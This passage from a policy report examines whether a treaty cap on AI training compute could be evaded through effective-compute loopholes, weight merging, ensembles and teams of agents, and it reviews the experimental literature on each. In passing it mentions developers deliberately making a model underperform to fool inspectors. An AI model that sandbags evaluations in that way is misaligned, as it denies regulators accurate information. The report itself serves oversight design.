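A treaty could forbid any system whose effective compute exceeds 10^24 FLOP, regardless of how the developer made it. This would cover all four test cases without a legal definition of merging or distillation, a large advantage over the rules now in force. But one system can have many effective-compute figures.

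The equivalent training compute depends heavily on the task. Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific text was worth about 5 times the training compute on science and engineering tests and more than 67 times on mathematics tests. For InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, the gain was more than 3,900 times at following instructions, but there was none on many standard language tests. A treaty could use loss, which changes smoothly, but loss is a weaker guide to what a system can do. Figures from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, show that the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. GPT-4.5 ranks above o3 on pretraining loss, where lower is better, but o3 has the higher capability score, 149 to 137. Averaging over many tests reduces the dependence on any one task, though mediocre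 results elsewhere could then mask a system's dangerous ability in one field.

The result also depends on the reference method. Ho and colleagues found slopes of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12 for the three LLaMA families and couldn't explain why the last was so low. If the merge in case A gained only 0.03 in score, the lowest slope would put it at 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP and the highest at 0.98 × 10^24, so the choice of slope would determine whether the model was legal. Ho and colleagues also left distilled models out of their estimate of progress because the teacher's compute would distort the relationship. Treaty inspectors would have to do the same when drawing their reference curve, and could find fewer suitable models as distillation spreads.

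The size of the equivalent training run also depends on the year. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has been falling about sixfold a year. An older estimate in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) has it halving every eight months, or falling about 2.8-fold a year. The table shows how each rate would affect a cap fixed at 10^24 actual FLOP.

| Years after the cap begins | Effective compute of a run at the cap, if methods improve 2.8-fold a year | The same, if methods improve sixfold a year | Cap that would hold capability steady at the sixfold rate |
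|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 8 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

At the sixfold rate, the cap would have to fall within about two years and seven months to 10^22 FLOP, the level below which MIRI's draft treaty requires no permission. The true rate is very uncertain, and Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Their central estimate rises to ninefold when they look only at the models with the most efficient training methods. That figure may be the better guide for a treaty, because a state trying to evade the cap would use the best methods available. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test whether progress is faster for large runs than for small ones.

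A cap might slow this research, but probably not by much. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) examined how much compute researchers had used to develop past innovations. He found that half of those in his catalogue would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model.

Expressing the limit in effective compute corrects for the drift as long as the reference method never changes. The May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 fixed its comparison model in 2024, but the wording quoted in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* didn't specify the tests, referring only to benchmarks "commonly used" for the best models. Common benchmarks get harder every year, and old reference models eventually fail them completely. GPT-2 would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics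 problems, and if the reference method's score stays at zero as compute increases, inspectors can't use it to derive a compute figure. Updating the reference method would bring back the drift.

Judging that a system exceeds the cap also requires a reference curve that extends above the cap. Hoffmann and colleagues warned of significant uncertainty when extrapolating over many orders of magnitude. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested their formula by fitting it to smaller runs and predicting larger ones, and the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. The treaty would prohibit training larger reference models to fix this, so inspectors would have to extrapolate or rely on models from before the treaty, which were made with a mixture of methods. The error might be tolerable for a merge just above the cap, but an estimate that an ensemble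 was worth ten or fifty times the cap would be little more than a guess. This would hardly matter if inspectors only needed to know whether the system exceeded the cap.

Effective compute also has the same timing problem as capability tests, so it can't replace permission granted before training. Heim and Koessler add that a developer could deliberately make a model underperform, and that outside checks might expose a company's trade secrets. They think a standard measure based on an agreed basket of tests could one day serve as the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, but they advise against using effective compute in regulation for now.

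### Uses that tolerate error

Heim and Koessler think effective compute is best suited to use inside companies. They cite safety policies from Anthropic (2023), OpenAI (2023) and Google DeepMind (2024), under which the companies use effective compute to help decide when to test a model for dangerous capabilities. A developer has its own reference runs and knows its own methods, and a wrong estimate only makes a test somewhat early or late.

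It is unclear whether the three companies still schedule tests this way. In their recent public debate about a shared standard, Anthropic and OpenAI have argued for other measures. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed pretraining loss. According to IT之家, Kaplan replied in December that regulators should combine capability scores with direct tests, outside auditors and other checks.

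Inspectors could also use the curve to look for cheating. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, suggest that regulators estimate a model's training compute from its performance and investigate models that do unusually well for the compute their developers report. The cause might be an undeclared run, a better algorithm or an undisclosed teacher, and inspectors couldn't tell which from the discrepancy alone. They might also overlook a small discrepancy. Erben and colleagues note that two good-faith counts of the same run's FLOP can differ by a factor of two, so the merge in case A, at 1.8 times its apparent compute, might attract no attention. The student in case C would stand out if it performed anywhere near the cap, because its own training used only a twelfth of the compute the cap allows.

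## Experiments on merging weights

The merged model's score in case A was invented. Experiments on real models give a better idea of what a developer could gain by training ten copies of one base model and averaging their parameters. Nearly all successful merges combine models trained from the same starting model. That starting model has to come from its own training run, which inspectors can hold to the treaty's cap.

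### Why averaging parameters can work

Whether averaging two models produces a good one depends on their training history. A model's parameters depend on one another, so a point halfway between two good settings could easily be a bad one. The possible settings can be pictured as a landscape in which each point is one setting of all the parameters and the height is the loss. Training moves a model downhill until it settles in a low-lying region, or basin. If two models settle in the same basin, the loss usually stays low along the straight line between them, including at the midpoint, which is their average.

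Shared training puts models in the same basin. *Model Merging*, a conference tutorial by Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone, describes an experiment in which Jonathan Frankle and colleagues trained a network for a while, split it into copies and continued training each with different random variation. The copies ended in the same basin if they had shared enough training before the split, whereas networks trained independently from the start did not. Fine-tuned copies of a pre-trained model share a long training history, so averaging their weights often works.

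The plain average of n fine-tuned models is:

θ(merged) = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₙ) / n

Each θ is the complete list of one model's parameters. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) works instead with the changes that fine-tuning made. If θ₀ is the base model, the task vector of model i is τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀, and the merged model is:

θ(merged) = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

The developer chooses the coefficient λ, usually by testing several values. Setting λ to 1/n gives the plain average. A higher value preserves more of each model's change but may move the parameters too far from their starting values.

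Suppose a model has only two parameters. The base model is at (5, 5), and fine-tuning moves copy A to (9, 6) and copy B to (7, 2). Their task vectors are (4, 1) and (2, −3), and the average of the two copies is (8, 4). If the best possible setting is (8, 4.5) and the loss is the squared distance from it, A's loss is 3.25, B's is 7.25 and the average's is 0.25. The copies missed the best setting in different directions, so averaging cancelled most of the error. Adding both task vectors to the base in full (λ = 1) gives (11, 3) and a loss of 11.25, which is worse than the base model's 9.25.

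The second parameter also shows how merging can destroy a skill. Fine-tuning raised it by 1 in A and lowered it by 3 in B, so the average lowers it by only 1. If B's new skill depended on that change, the merged model loses most of it. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) presents a method to reduce this interference. The method first resets all but the largest changes in each task vector, typically keeping the top 20 per cent. For each parameter, it then compares the total upward and downward changes and averages only those in the direction with the larger total. In the example, without the first step, the downward change of 3 exceeds the upward change of 1, so TIES applies B's change in full and produces (8, 2).

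### Models with no shared history

Two models trained from different random starting points usually lie in different basins, even if they behave identically. Averaging can change behavior even in a tiny model that multiplies its input by one parameter and then by another. The settings (1, 4) and (4, 1) both multiply the input by 4, but their average, (2.5, 2.5), multiplies it by 6.25. The settings (2, 2) and (−2, −2) also multiply the input by 4, but their average, (0, 0), always outputs zero.

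*Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (Maurya, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same problem occurs in transformers, the usual design for language models. Some of a transformer's parameter matrices affect the output only through their product, so averaging each matrix separately can distort the product by any amount. The paper's method merges the products and then splits the result back into matrices. It improves on earlier merging methods but still starts from fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model.

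Other researchers have tried aligning separately trained models before averaging them. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) reordered the units inside one network to match those of another, which leaves its behaviour unchanged. For small image-recognition networks, this removed the ridge of high loss between the two. They also found a counterexample to the theory that reordering always brings networks into one basin, or region of low loss. Combining more than two networks is harder. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that the *Git Re-Basin* procedure for doing so aligns each network with the average of the others, which may not lie in a basin.

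The most advanced attempt on language models is by Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. They reorder the parts of both models, rotate and rescale their internal coordinates, and use gradient descent to find the adjustments that most reduce the loss along the line between the models. The ridge almost disappeared at 160 million parameters, but a small one remained at billions of parameters. Removing the ridge only makes the merged model about as good as the two original models, and someone evading a cap needs it to be better. For now, merging therefore cannot turn the ten separately trained models of case B into one stronger model.

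### Merging copies of one base

*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) prompted much of the current interest in merging. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP, an image model, 72 times on the same task with different training settings. The best copy classified 80.38 per cent of test images correctly, while averaging the weights of all 72 gave 79.97 per cent. They then added copies to the average one at a time, starting with the best, and kept only those that didn't lower accuracy on a separate set of images. This selective average scored 81.03 per cent. With a much larger model, the same procedure raised accuracy from 90.78 to 90.94 per cent, a record at the time. Developers often train many copies anyway to find good settings, so they can get this improvement without further training. Under a rule that counted all 72 runs, however, the gain would be small for the amount of compute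 counted.

Merging copies with different skills is harder. In the TIES experiments, versions of the language model T5-Large, each fine-tuned for one task, scored an average of 88.8 on their own tasks. A single model trained on all the tasks scored 88.1. Simply averaging the separate versions' weights produced a model that scored only 59.6, and TIES raised this to 76.9 at best.

Larger models lose less performance when merged. Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, fine-tuned versions of Google's PaLM-2 with 1 to 64 billion parameters on eight types of task and ran 384 merging experiments. Merging eight fine-tuned copies of the ordinary 8-billion-parameter pre-trained model preserved 39 per cent of the copies' performance on their own tasks, compared with 86 per cent when the base model had already learned to follow instructions. For the largest instruction-tuned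 models, the four merging methods they compared performed about equally well, so a developer working at the scale a treaty would cover might only need to average the weights.

The same experiments provide the best evidence that merging can add general ability. The merged models usually beat the base model on types of task that none of the specialists had trained on. Merges of more than six specialists, each with at least 24 billion parameters, also beat a single model trained on all eight types of training task together. Yadav, Vu and colleagues suggest that combining many specialists averages out the noise in each.

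Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, measured how the benefit changes with the number of specialists. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine subjects in mathematics, science and programming, and evaluated 10,866 merges. The average loss followed this formula:

L = L∞(N) + A(N)/(k + b)

Here k is the number of merged specialists, N is the size of the base model and b is a small constant. L∞ is the floor that the loss approaches as k grows, and A sets how much merging more specialists can lower the loss. Each task vector consists of a change common to all the specialists and a change specific to one. Averaging k task vectors shrinks the variance of the specific part in proportion to 1/k, which explains the formula's 1/k shape. Averaging doesn't affect the common part, so the base model and the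 common change determine the floor.

With b set to zero, adding a second specialist reduces the loss by half of A, while adding a tenth reduces it by only a ninetieth of A. In the experiments, merging six of the nine specialists gave over 90 per cent of the total improvement, and scores on practical benchmarks levelled off even sooner. Part of the early improvement probably comes from covering more subjects, since the main test averages nine subjects and a single specialist is weak in most of them. The specialists were also trained on solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1, so some of their skill came from distillation.

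Wang and colleagues report that merging specialist models comes close to the performance of one model trained on all subjects, while using negligible computing time. The computing time can only be negligible if it excludes training the specialists. Leaving that out is fair for a company that downloads the specialists from the internet, but a treaty inspector would want to include it.

### Training apart and joining later

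Fine-tuning runs are usually small, but the experiments closest to the treaty problem do a substantial share of the training in separate runs. They then compare the combined system with a single model that received the same total amount of training.

In **Branch-Train-Merge**, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) used half their compute to train one model on mixed text. They then made eight copies and divided the other half among them, training each copy on one kind of text, such as web pages or American court opinions. They did no training after joining the copies. They measured perplexity, which rises and falls with loss, so lower is better. Predicting together, the eight copies, each with 1.3 billion parameters, reached 14.6 across sixteen kinds of text, half of them new. A single 1.3-billion-parameter model trained for the same number of steps reached 16.3.

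Merging the eight copies into one model worked less well. On the eight familiar kinds of text, the plain average had a perplexity of 18.0, worse than the single model's 14.2. A weighted average reached 13.4, but its weights depended on the text, so Li and colleagues had to build a different merged model for each kind. Choosing the most suitable specialist, with no averaging, gave 13.8. About half of the weighted average's improvement over the single model therefore came from having the right specialist, and the rest came from averaging.

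Two further tests showed that the method depends on the shared training phase and on dividing the text by subject. Without the shared phase, averaging gave perplexities in the thousands, although all the copies had started from the same random parameters. When Li and colleagues divided the text among the copies at random, the ensemble scored 18.9, worse than the single model, so splitting a general training run into pieces doesn't reproduce the method's results.

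Their largest experiment is the most favourable one for evasion. Over four rounds they trained 64 specialists with 350 million parameters each, starting the later ones from weighted averages of earlier ones. Together the specialists performed about as well as a single 1.3-billion-parameter model, which took 6,144 chip-hours to train, 2.4 times the specialists' 2,565. Some of this saving came from chips spending less time exchanging data, so the saving in FLOP was probably smaller. The experiment was also far below the treaty cap. Even at full rated speed, the Nvidia V100 chips they used would perform less than 3 × 10^21 FLOP in 6,144 chip-hours, under 1/300 of the cap. The advantage might grow with scale, since *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024) reports that a follow-up study found that the best number of specialists increases with data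 and compute.

**Branch-Train-MiX** (2024) adds a period of joint training. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues started from Meta's Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, already trained on 2 trillion tokens. They trained one copy on mathematics, one on programming and one on Wikipedia, using 453 billion tokens in all. They then built a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains several alternative blocks and a small router selects which ones process each token. The blocks came from the three specialists and the original model, and the remaining parameters were plain averages. Finally, they trained the whole model on another 80 billion tokens so that the parts learned to work together.

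The combined model averaged 47.9 across a range of tests, against 44.5 for a single ordinary model trained on the same data. Much of the difference comes from the mixture design, which uses 11.1 billion parameters for each token instead of about 7 billion. For a fairer comparison, Sukhbaatar and colleagues turned the original Llama-2 into a mixture at the start and trained it as one model. It scored 47.3 after using about 9 per cent more chip time, so training the parts separately was only slightly better than training them together. The joint phase was essential, because the same specialists scored 43.4 as a plain ensemble, below the single ordinary model.

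**FlexOlmo** (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) achieves something similar with little or no joint training. It is designed for organisations that want to build a model together without sharing private data. Each participant starts from the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. The participant adds a new block to every layer and trains it on 50 billion tokens of its own data, alongside the public model's block, which stays frozen. Because every new block is trained alongside the same frozen block, the new blocks also work fairly well with one another when combined in one model. Briefly training the router on public data is optional.

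In a test with four sources of data, the public model averaged 36.9, the best single specialist 42.5 and a plain average of all the models 39.6. FlexOlmo reached 46.7 without router training and 47.8 with it. A mixture trained jointly on all the data scored 46.3 with the same compute as FlexOlmo and 51.5 with twice as much. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute between those two points, FlexOlmo with router training matched joint training with about 1.2 times as much compute. That multiple covers only the training after the shared model. If the shared model's training is included, the benefit falls to a few per cent.

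| Experiment | Shared starting model | Training apart | Training after joining | Combined system against one model with similar compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-Train-Merge, eight copies | Half the total | Half the total, split equally | None | Perplexity 14.6 against 16.3 (lower is better) |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP | 5 × 10^21 FLOP | Score 47.9 against 47.3 |
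| FlexOlmo, four data sources | 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP | About 2 × 10^21 FLOP per specialist | Optional, router only | Score 47.8 against 46.3 |

The FLOP figures come from the 6ND formula, counting only the parameters active for each token. In both of the larger experiments, the shared model accounted for most of the total compute.

Shi and colleagues also applied their method to a stronger model already trained on 4 trillion tokens. They divided a further 150 billion tokens among three parts. The joined model averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for the standard release of OLMo-2, which continued from the same point with equal compute. The joined model was 33.6 points better than the starting model in mathematics but only 2.1 points better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It needed 2.5 times as much inference compute as the standard release.

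### What the merge in case A would gain

In case A, each copy trains on 240 billion tokens after a base run of 2 trillion. The proportions are similar in Branch-Train-MiX, where the mathematics and programming specialists each trained on a little over 200 billion tokens.

The gain depends on what the ten copies are trained on. If they are all trained on the same material, the *Model soups* results suggest that merging them will help very little. If each is trained on a different subject, the merged model will be competent in all ten, though usually weaker than each specialist in its own field. It will likely improve somewhat in general ability too. With eight sources of data, FlexOlmo scored 60.4 on MMLU, while none of its parts scored above 56.5. This gain is small compared with the 40-point rise in mathematics, a skill that one of the parts already had. On present evidence, merging mainly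 combines skills the models already have and adds a little general ability.

A natural benchmark for case A is a single model trained on everything the base and the copies saw, which would take 1.84 × 10^24 FLOP. A merge usually performs worse than that model on familiar tasks and can match or beat it on unfamiliar ones. Applying FlexOlmo's multiple of 1.2 to the compute used to train the copies separately raises the figure to about 2 × 10^24. The merged model in case A is therefore probably equivalent to a single model trained with between 1 and 2 times the cap. Applying the 2.4-fold saving from the largest Branch-Train-Merge experiment to the whole total would give 4.4 × 10^24, but that saving was measured on an ensemble of very small models.

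Adding more copies would make little difference. A hundred copies would bring total compute to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, eleven times the cap. But under the law found by Wang and colleagues, going from ten copies to a hundred reduces the loss by less than a tenth of A. Total compute would then greatly overstate what the merged model can do.

Repeated merging is a more serious problem. If developers train copies, merge them, and use the result as the base for the next round, the floor can fall each time. When the rounds are short, the process is one large training run carried out in several places. Raffel and colleagues cite INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with merges at intervals. Thirty independent providers across three continents contributed computing power, and the training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the 6ND formula. A treaty that treated every stretch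 between merges as a new run could miss almost all of that compute. The MIRI draft has no rule for adding up successive runs, whereas the European guidelines count them together.

### Weights that resist merging

Some researchers are trying to make published models impossible to merge, usually to protect the publisher's property or to stop people from weakening a model's safety training. A treaty could in principle require such protection for any model released to the public.

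One approach is to change a model's parameters without changing its behaviour. The settings (1, 4) and (4, 1) in the earlier example do the same thing but average badly, so a publisher could release whichever version is less compatible with other people's models. *Model Unmerging* (2025) presents MergeLock, which alters a transformer's attention matrices in this way. Better merging methods undo such changes. Maurya and colleagues merge the products of these matrices, which MergeLock leaves unchanged, so their method would probably overcome at least part of the protection.

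In *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025) instead spread the information important to a task across the model's layers and reshape its parameters so that merging causes destructive interference. In tests on image models and on language models including Llama 2 and Mistral, the method cut the accuracy of merged models by up to 90 per cent, while the protected model lost less than 1.5 per cent.

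Jang, Kim and colleagues, in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, build protection against merging into fine-tuning. Merging usually multiplies a task vector by a coefficient, so they train the model to work with the task vector at full strength and fail when anyone rescales it. Unlike MergeLock, this also works for adapters, small sets of extra parameters that developers often publish without the full model. Jang and colleagues note that the earlier defences need the complete weights.

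Such protection would not stop the developer in case A, who owns all ten copies and has no reason to apply it. At most, it would hinder outsiders who merge models that other people have published, and it cannot be added to the many models already downloaded. A protected model also answers questions normally, so it can still be used in an ensemble or to train a student model.

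## Experiments on ensembles and teams of models

Combining the outputs of the ten models in case B changes no parameters, so inspectors can find a training run for each model but none for the group. The developer does not have to train the ten models itself, because it could download some and rent others from companies that run them.

Combining models takes extra computation each time somebody asks a question. At two operations per parameter per token, a 70-billion-parameter model uses 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer, and ten of them use 1.4 × 10^15. How much the developer gains depends mostly on whether the models make the same mistakes.

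### Why averaging helps and where it stops

Suppose two models predict the next word of a text. The first gives the correct word a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. The log-loss of a prediction is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so the two losses are 0.105 and 2.303, with a mean of 1.204. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.5, which has a loss of only 0.693. The same holds for any number of models:

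−ln[(q₁ + … + qₙ)/n] ≤ −(ln q₁ + … + ln qₙ)/n

Each q is one model's probability for the correct word. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) proves this from the fact that the ordinary average of positive numbers is never smaller than their geometric mean. The ensemble is guaranteed to do at least as well as its average member, but it can do worse than its best member, as in the example, where the first model alone does much better than the pair.

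A second result shows how quickly the gain runs out. Suppose n models each estimate a number. Their errors average zero, each error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The average error then combines n variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n² = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

Adding models shrinks only the second term. The first term, the error the models share, remains no matter how many are added. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit for groups of language models whose answers are either right or wrong. When the models' errors are all equally correlated, the group's error rate does not necessarily fall to zero as the group grows.

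Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) report two measured values of ρ for case B in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions whose answers people can only estimate, and measured the errors in powers of ten. Across the questions, the correlation between errors was 0.591 for two different models and 0.906 for two answers from the same model.

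| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Variance of the ten-member average | Independent models that would do as well | Cut in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10σ² | 10 | 68% |
| 0.591 | 0.63σ² | 1.6 | 21% |
| 0.906 | 0.92σ² | 1.1 | 4% |

The third column is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), and "typical error" means the square root of the variance. Ten models trained on different data probably belong near the middle row, and ten trained on the same text would fall somewhat lower. Even the middle row overstates the benefit of combining models, because the formula assumes that all ten are equally good. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 4,928 mixtures of models, and none did significantly better than the best team made from a single model.

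Combining models from different companies helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different makers and designs.

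### An ensemble against one larger model

The 1.6 in the table is not a multiple of training compute. Under the scaling law with an exponent of 0.15, ten times the compute removes about 29 per cent of the loss above the floor. The ensemble in case B therefore matches a single run of 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP only if averaging also removes about 29 per cent of that loss.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared pairs and triples of models with single models that used the same total training compute. Most of the ensembles had higher loss, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. The gain from averaging shrinks with size because larger models disagree less, but the gain from making a single model larger shrinks faster. If both trends continue, ensembles will eventually have the lower loss at equal compute. Some already do on specialised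 material such as chess games and chemical formulas, where models disagree more.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured how much disagreement models lose when they share part of their training:

share of disagreement lost ≈ 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

Here b/T is the fraction of training that the models had in common. In case A, the ten copies share 8.4 × 10^23 of their 9.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so an ensemble of them would have about 82 per cent less disagreement than one of fully separate models. This estimate extrapolates from experiments in which the copies saw the same data in different orders. The copies in case A are trained on different subjects, which should preserve more disagreement.

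Ensembles do best when data is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited training data to 200 million tokens of text but set no limit on computation. They estimated that a single model would approach a loss of 3.43 as its size increased without limit. An ensemble of 300-million-parameter models approached 3.34 as they added members, and three members were enough to get below 3.43. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) similarly reports that, with a fixed body of text, four-member ensembles had losses 0.12 to 0.20 lower than the corresponding larger single models.

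A developer under a cap of 10^24 FLOP runs out of permitted compute before it runs out of web text, but specialised text may be scarce. When Kim, Kotha and colleagues continued training on mathematical material, an ensemble that used 4 billion tokens outperformed ordinary training on all 73 billion. Ensembles could similarly help a state with a small archive of specialised text, such as weapons research.

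### Voting and checking

Averaging probabilities works only when the models divide text into the same tokens, so most combined systems use finished answers instead. In a **vote**, the system returns the most common answer. A system with a **checker** generates many answers and keeps one that passes a test. With **routing**, a program picks one model for each question and runs only that model. In a **team of agents**, the models read one another's work or take different parts of a task.

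Shared errors limit the accuracy of votes, as they do that of averages. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave the same legal questions to 15 models. The best model got 90.5 per cent right, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3 per cent, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average, so they often outvoted the models that were right.

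With a perfect checker, the same 15 models would have scored 98.4 per cent. Checkers also make repeated attempts by one model worthwhile. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem and its attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4 per cent. On some real problems the model's chance is zero, so more attempts don't help.

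Each attempt requires generating a full answer and then checking it. For computer programs and formal proofs, a machine can do the checking easily and well. Elsewhere, developers often rely on a reward model to score the answers, and it makes mistakes. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) concludes from a simplified mathematical model that extra attempts are a better use of compute than extra training when the reward model is good and the task is fairly easy. The advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. Treaty designers should therefore worry more about ensembles in code and mathematics than in fields where checking an answer requires a slow laboratory experiment.

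### Mixture-of-Agents and its successors

In 2024 a group of freely downloadable models appeared to overtake the best commercial model. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave each question to six open models. All six then read the six answers and wrote improved ones, and a final model combined those into a single reply. This system scored 65.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.5. The benchmark has 805 everyday instructions, and the score is the share of replies that a GPT-4 judge prefers to a reference reply, adjusted for length. It measures how pleasing the replies are more than how well a model can solve hard problems.

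The system calls a model thirteen times per question, but that number understates the compute used, because models need compute to read as well as to write. If every answer has 1,000 tokens, the thirteen calls write 13,000 tokens and read another 42,000, so the reply takes about 55 times as much compute as one model's answer. A two-layer version that skips the middle round takes about 13 times as much as one model's answer. The compute chart in the paper shows much lower figures because Wang and colleagues used it to estimate waiting time and counted only the most demanding model in each layer.

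They attributed the success partly to diversity. A two-layer version scored 61.3 when six different models supplied the first answers, and 56.7 when one model supplied all six. That model was apparently Qwen1.5-110B, which is listed with the same score in another of their experiments. In that experiment, six answers from a stronger model, WizardLM, led to a score of 63.8, higher than the mixture of six models.

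*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) followed this up by comparing repeated samples from one model with answers from different models, using the same model to combine them. Six samples from WizardLM scored 65.7, and one answer from each of six models scored 59.1. In more than 200 further experiments, quality and diversity both improved results, but quality mattered more, and adding different models usually lowered the average quality.

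Li, Lin and colleagues' results for three small models, specialising in general knowledge, code and mathematics, also allow a comparison with routing. The best single model averaged 54.7 across three tests, one in each field. Sending each test to the right specialist gives an average of 61.7 with one model call per question. The best of the 13 mixtures they tried averaged 60.0 with seven calls per question. Routing can't answer a question that none of the specialists could answer alone, but it lets a developer use the best model for each field with almost no extra computation.

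### Teams that talk

A team of agents usually performs better than one quick answer from one model, but it also uses much more compute, and many early studies didn't give the single model the same budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies to correct for this. In 474 comparisons where the single model could also take several samples or had a matched budget, the teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average, and they scored higher in only about a quarter. Six of the nine studies were designed to question the value of teams, so the average probably makes teams look worse than they are.

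He also ran his own test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on difficult exam questions. Five copies debated for three rounds, used 19,571 tokens per question and got 56.7 per cent right. A simple vote over sixteen separate answers used 13,982 tokens and got 58.1 per cent. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. After debating, all five copies agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of the questions, compared with 2.4 per cent when they answered separately.

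Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one model with five team designs on questions that require several linked facts, holding the number of reasoning tokens equal. The single model was best, or statistically tied for best, at every token budget except the smallest, which left no room for useful reasoning. Their theoretical explanation is that a message between agents can't contain more information about the answer than the material its author worked from, so a team can't outperform one model that reads everything and uses it perfectly. Real models use long or cluttered material imperfectly, so a team could do better in those cases.

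Whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent depends heavily on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, team design and task with matched compute. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than one agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, independent agents scored 70 per cent lower than one agent. Extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. This is a problem for a treaty because a permitted model would still mostly fail at the capabilities the treaty is meant to prevent, so extra agents may help there.

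*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) also provides some evidence that combining small models can make up for their size. Teams of them were about as accurate as much larger single models. A team of 8-billion-parameter models took 7.9 seconds per question, while a 32-billion-parameter model took 32.9. Training the 32-billion-parameter model would take four times as much compute as training an 8-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens.

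The table compares the main methods with a single model. Costs are multiples of one ordinary answer and assume models of equal size.

| Method | Cost | Single-model comparison | Combined against single |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging two or three models | 2 or 3 | One larger model with equal training compute | Usually higher loss |
| Vote of 15 models | 15 | Best model, one answer | 84.3 against 90.5 |
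| Routing among three specialists | 1 | Best specialist, one answer | 61.7 against 54.7 |
| Two-layer Mixture-of-Agents | About 13 | Six samples from the strongest model, then combined | 59.1 against 65.7 |
| Debate among five copies | About 22 | Vote over sixteen samples, at lower cost | 56.7 against 58.1 |

Most of these results weaken the commercial case for teams of agents, but they offer a treaty inspector little reassurance. Someone evading a cap wants the most capable system available and may not mind paying 20 times as much per answer. If sampling one model many times works as well as using a team, a rule aimed at groups of models would miss that method.

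### Trading training for inference

Researchers have tried to express this as an exchange rate between training and inference compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) summarises the simplest version, from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in which a developer who halves training compute and doubles inference compute gets the same performance.

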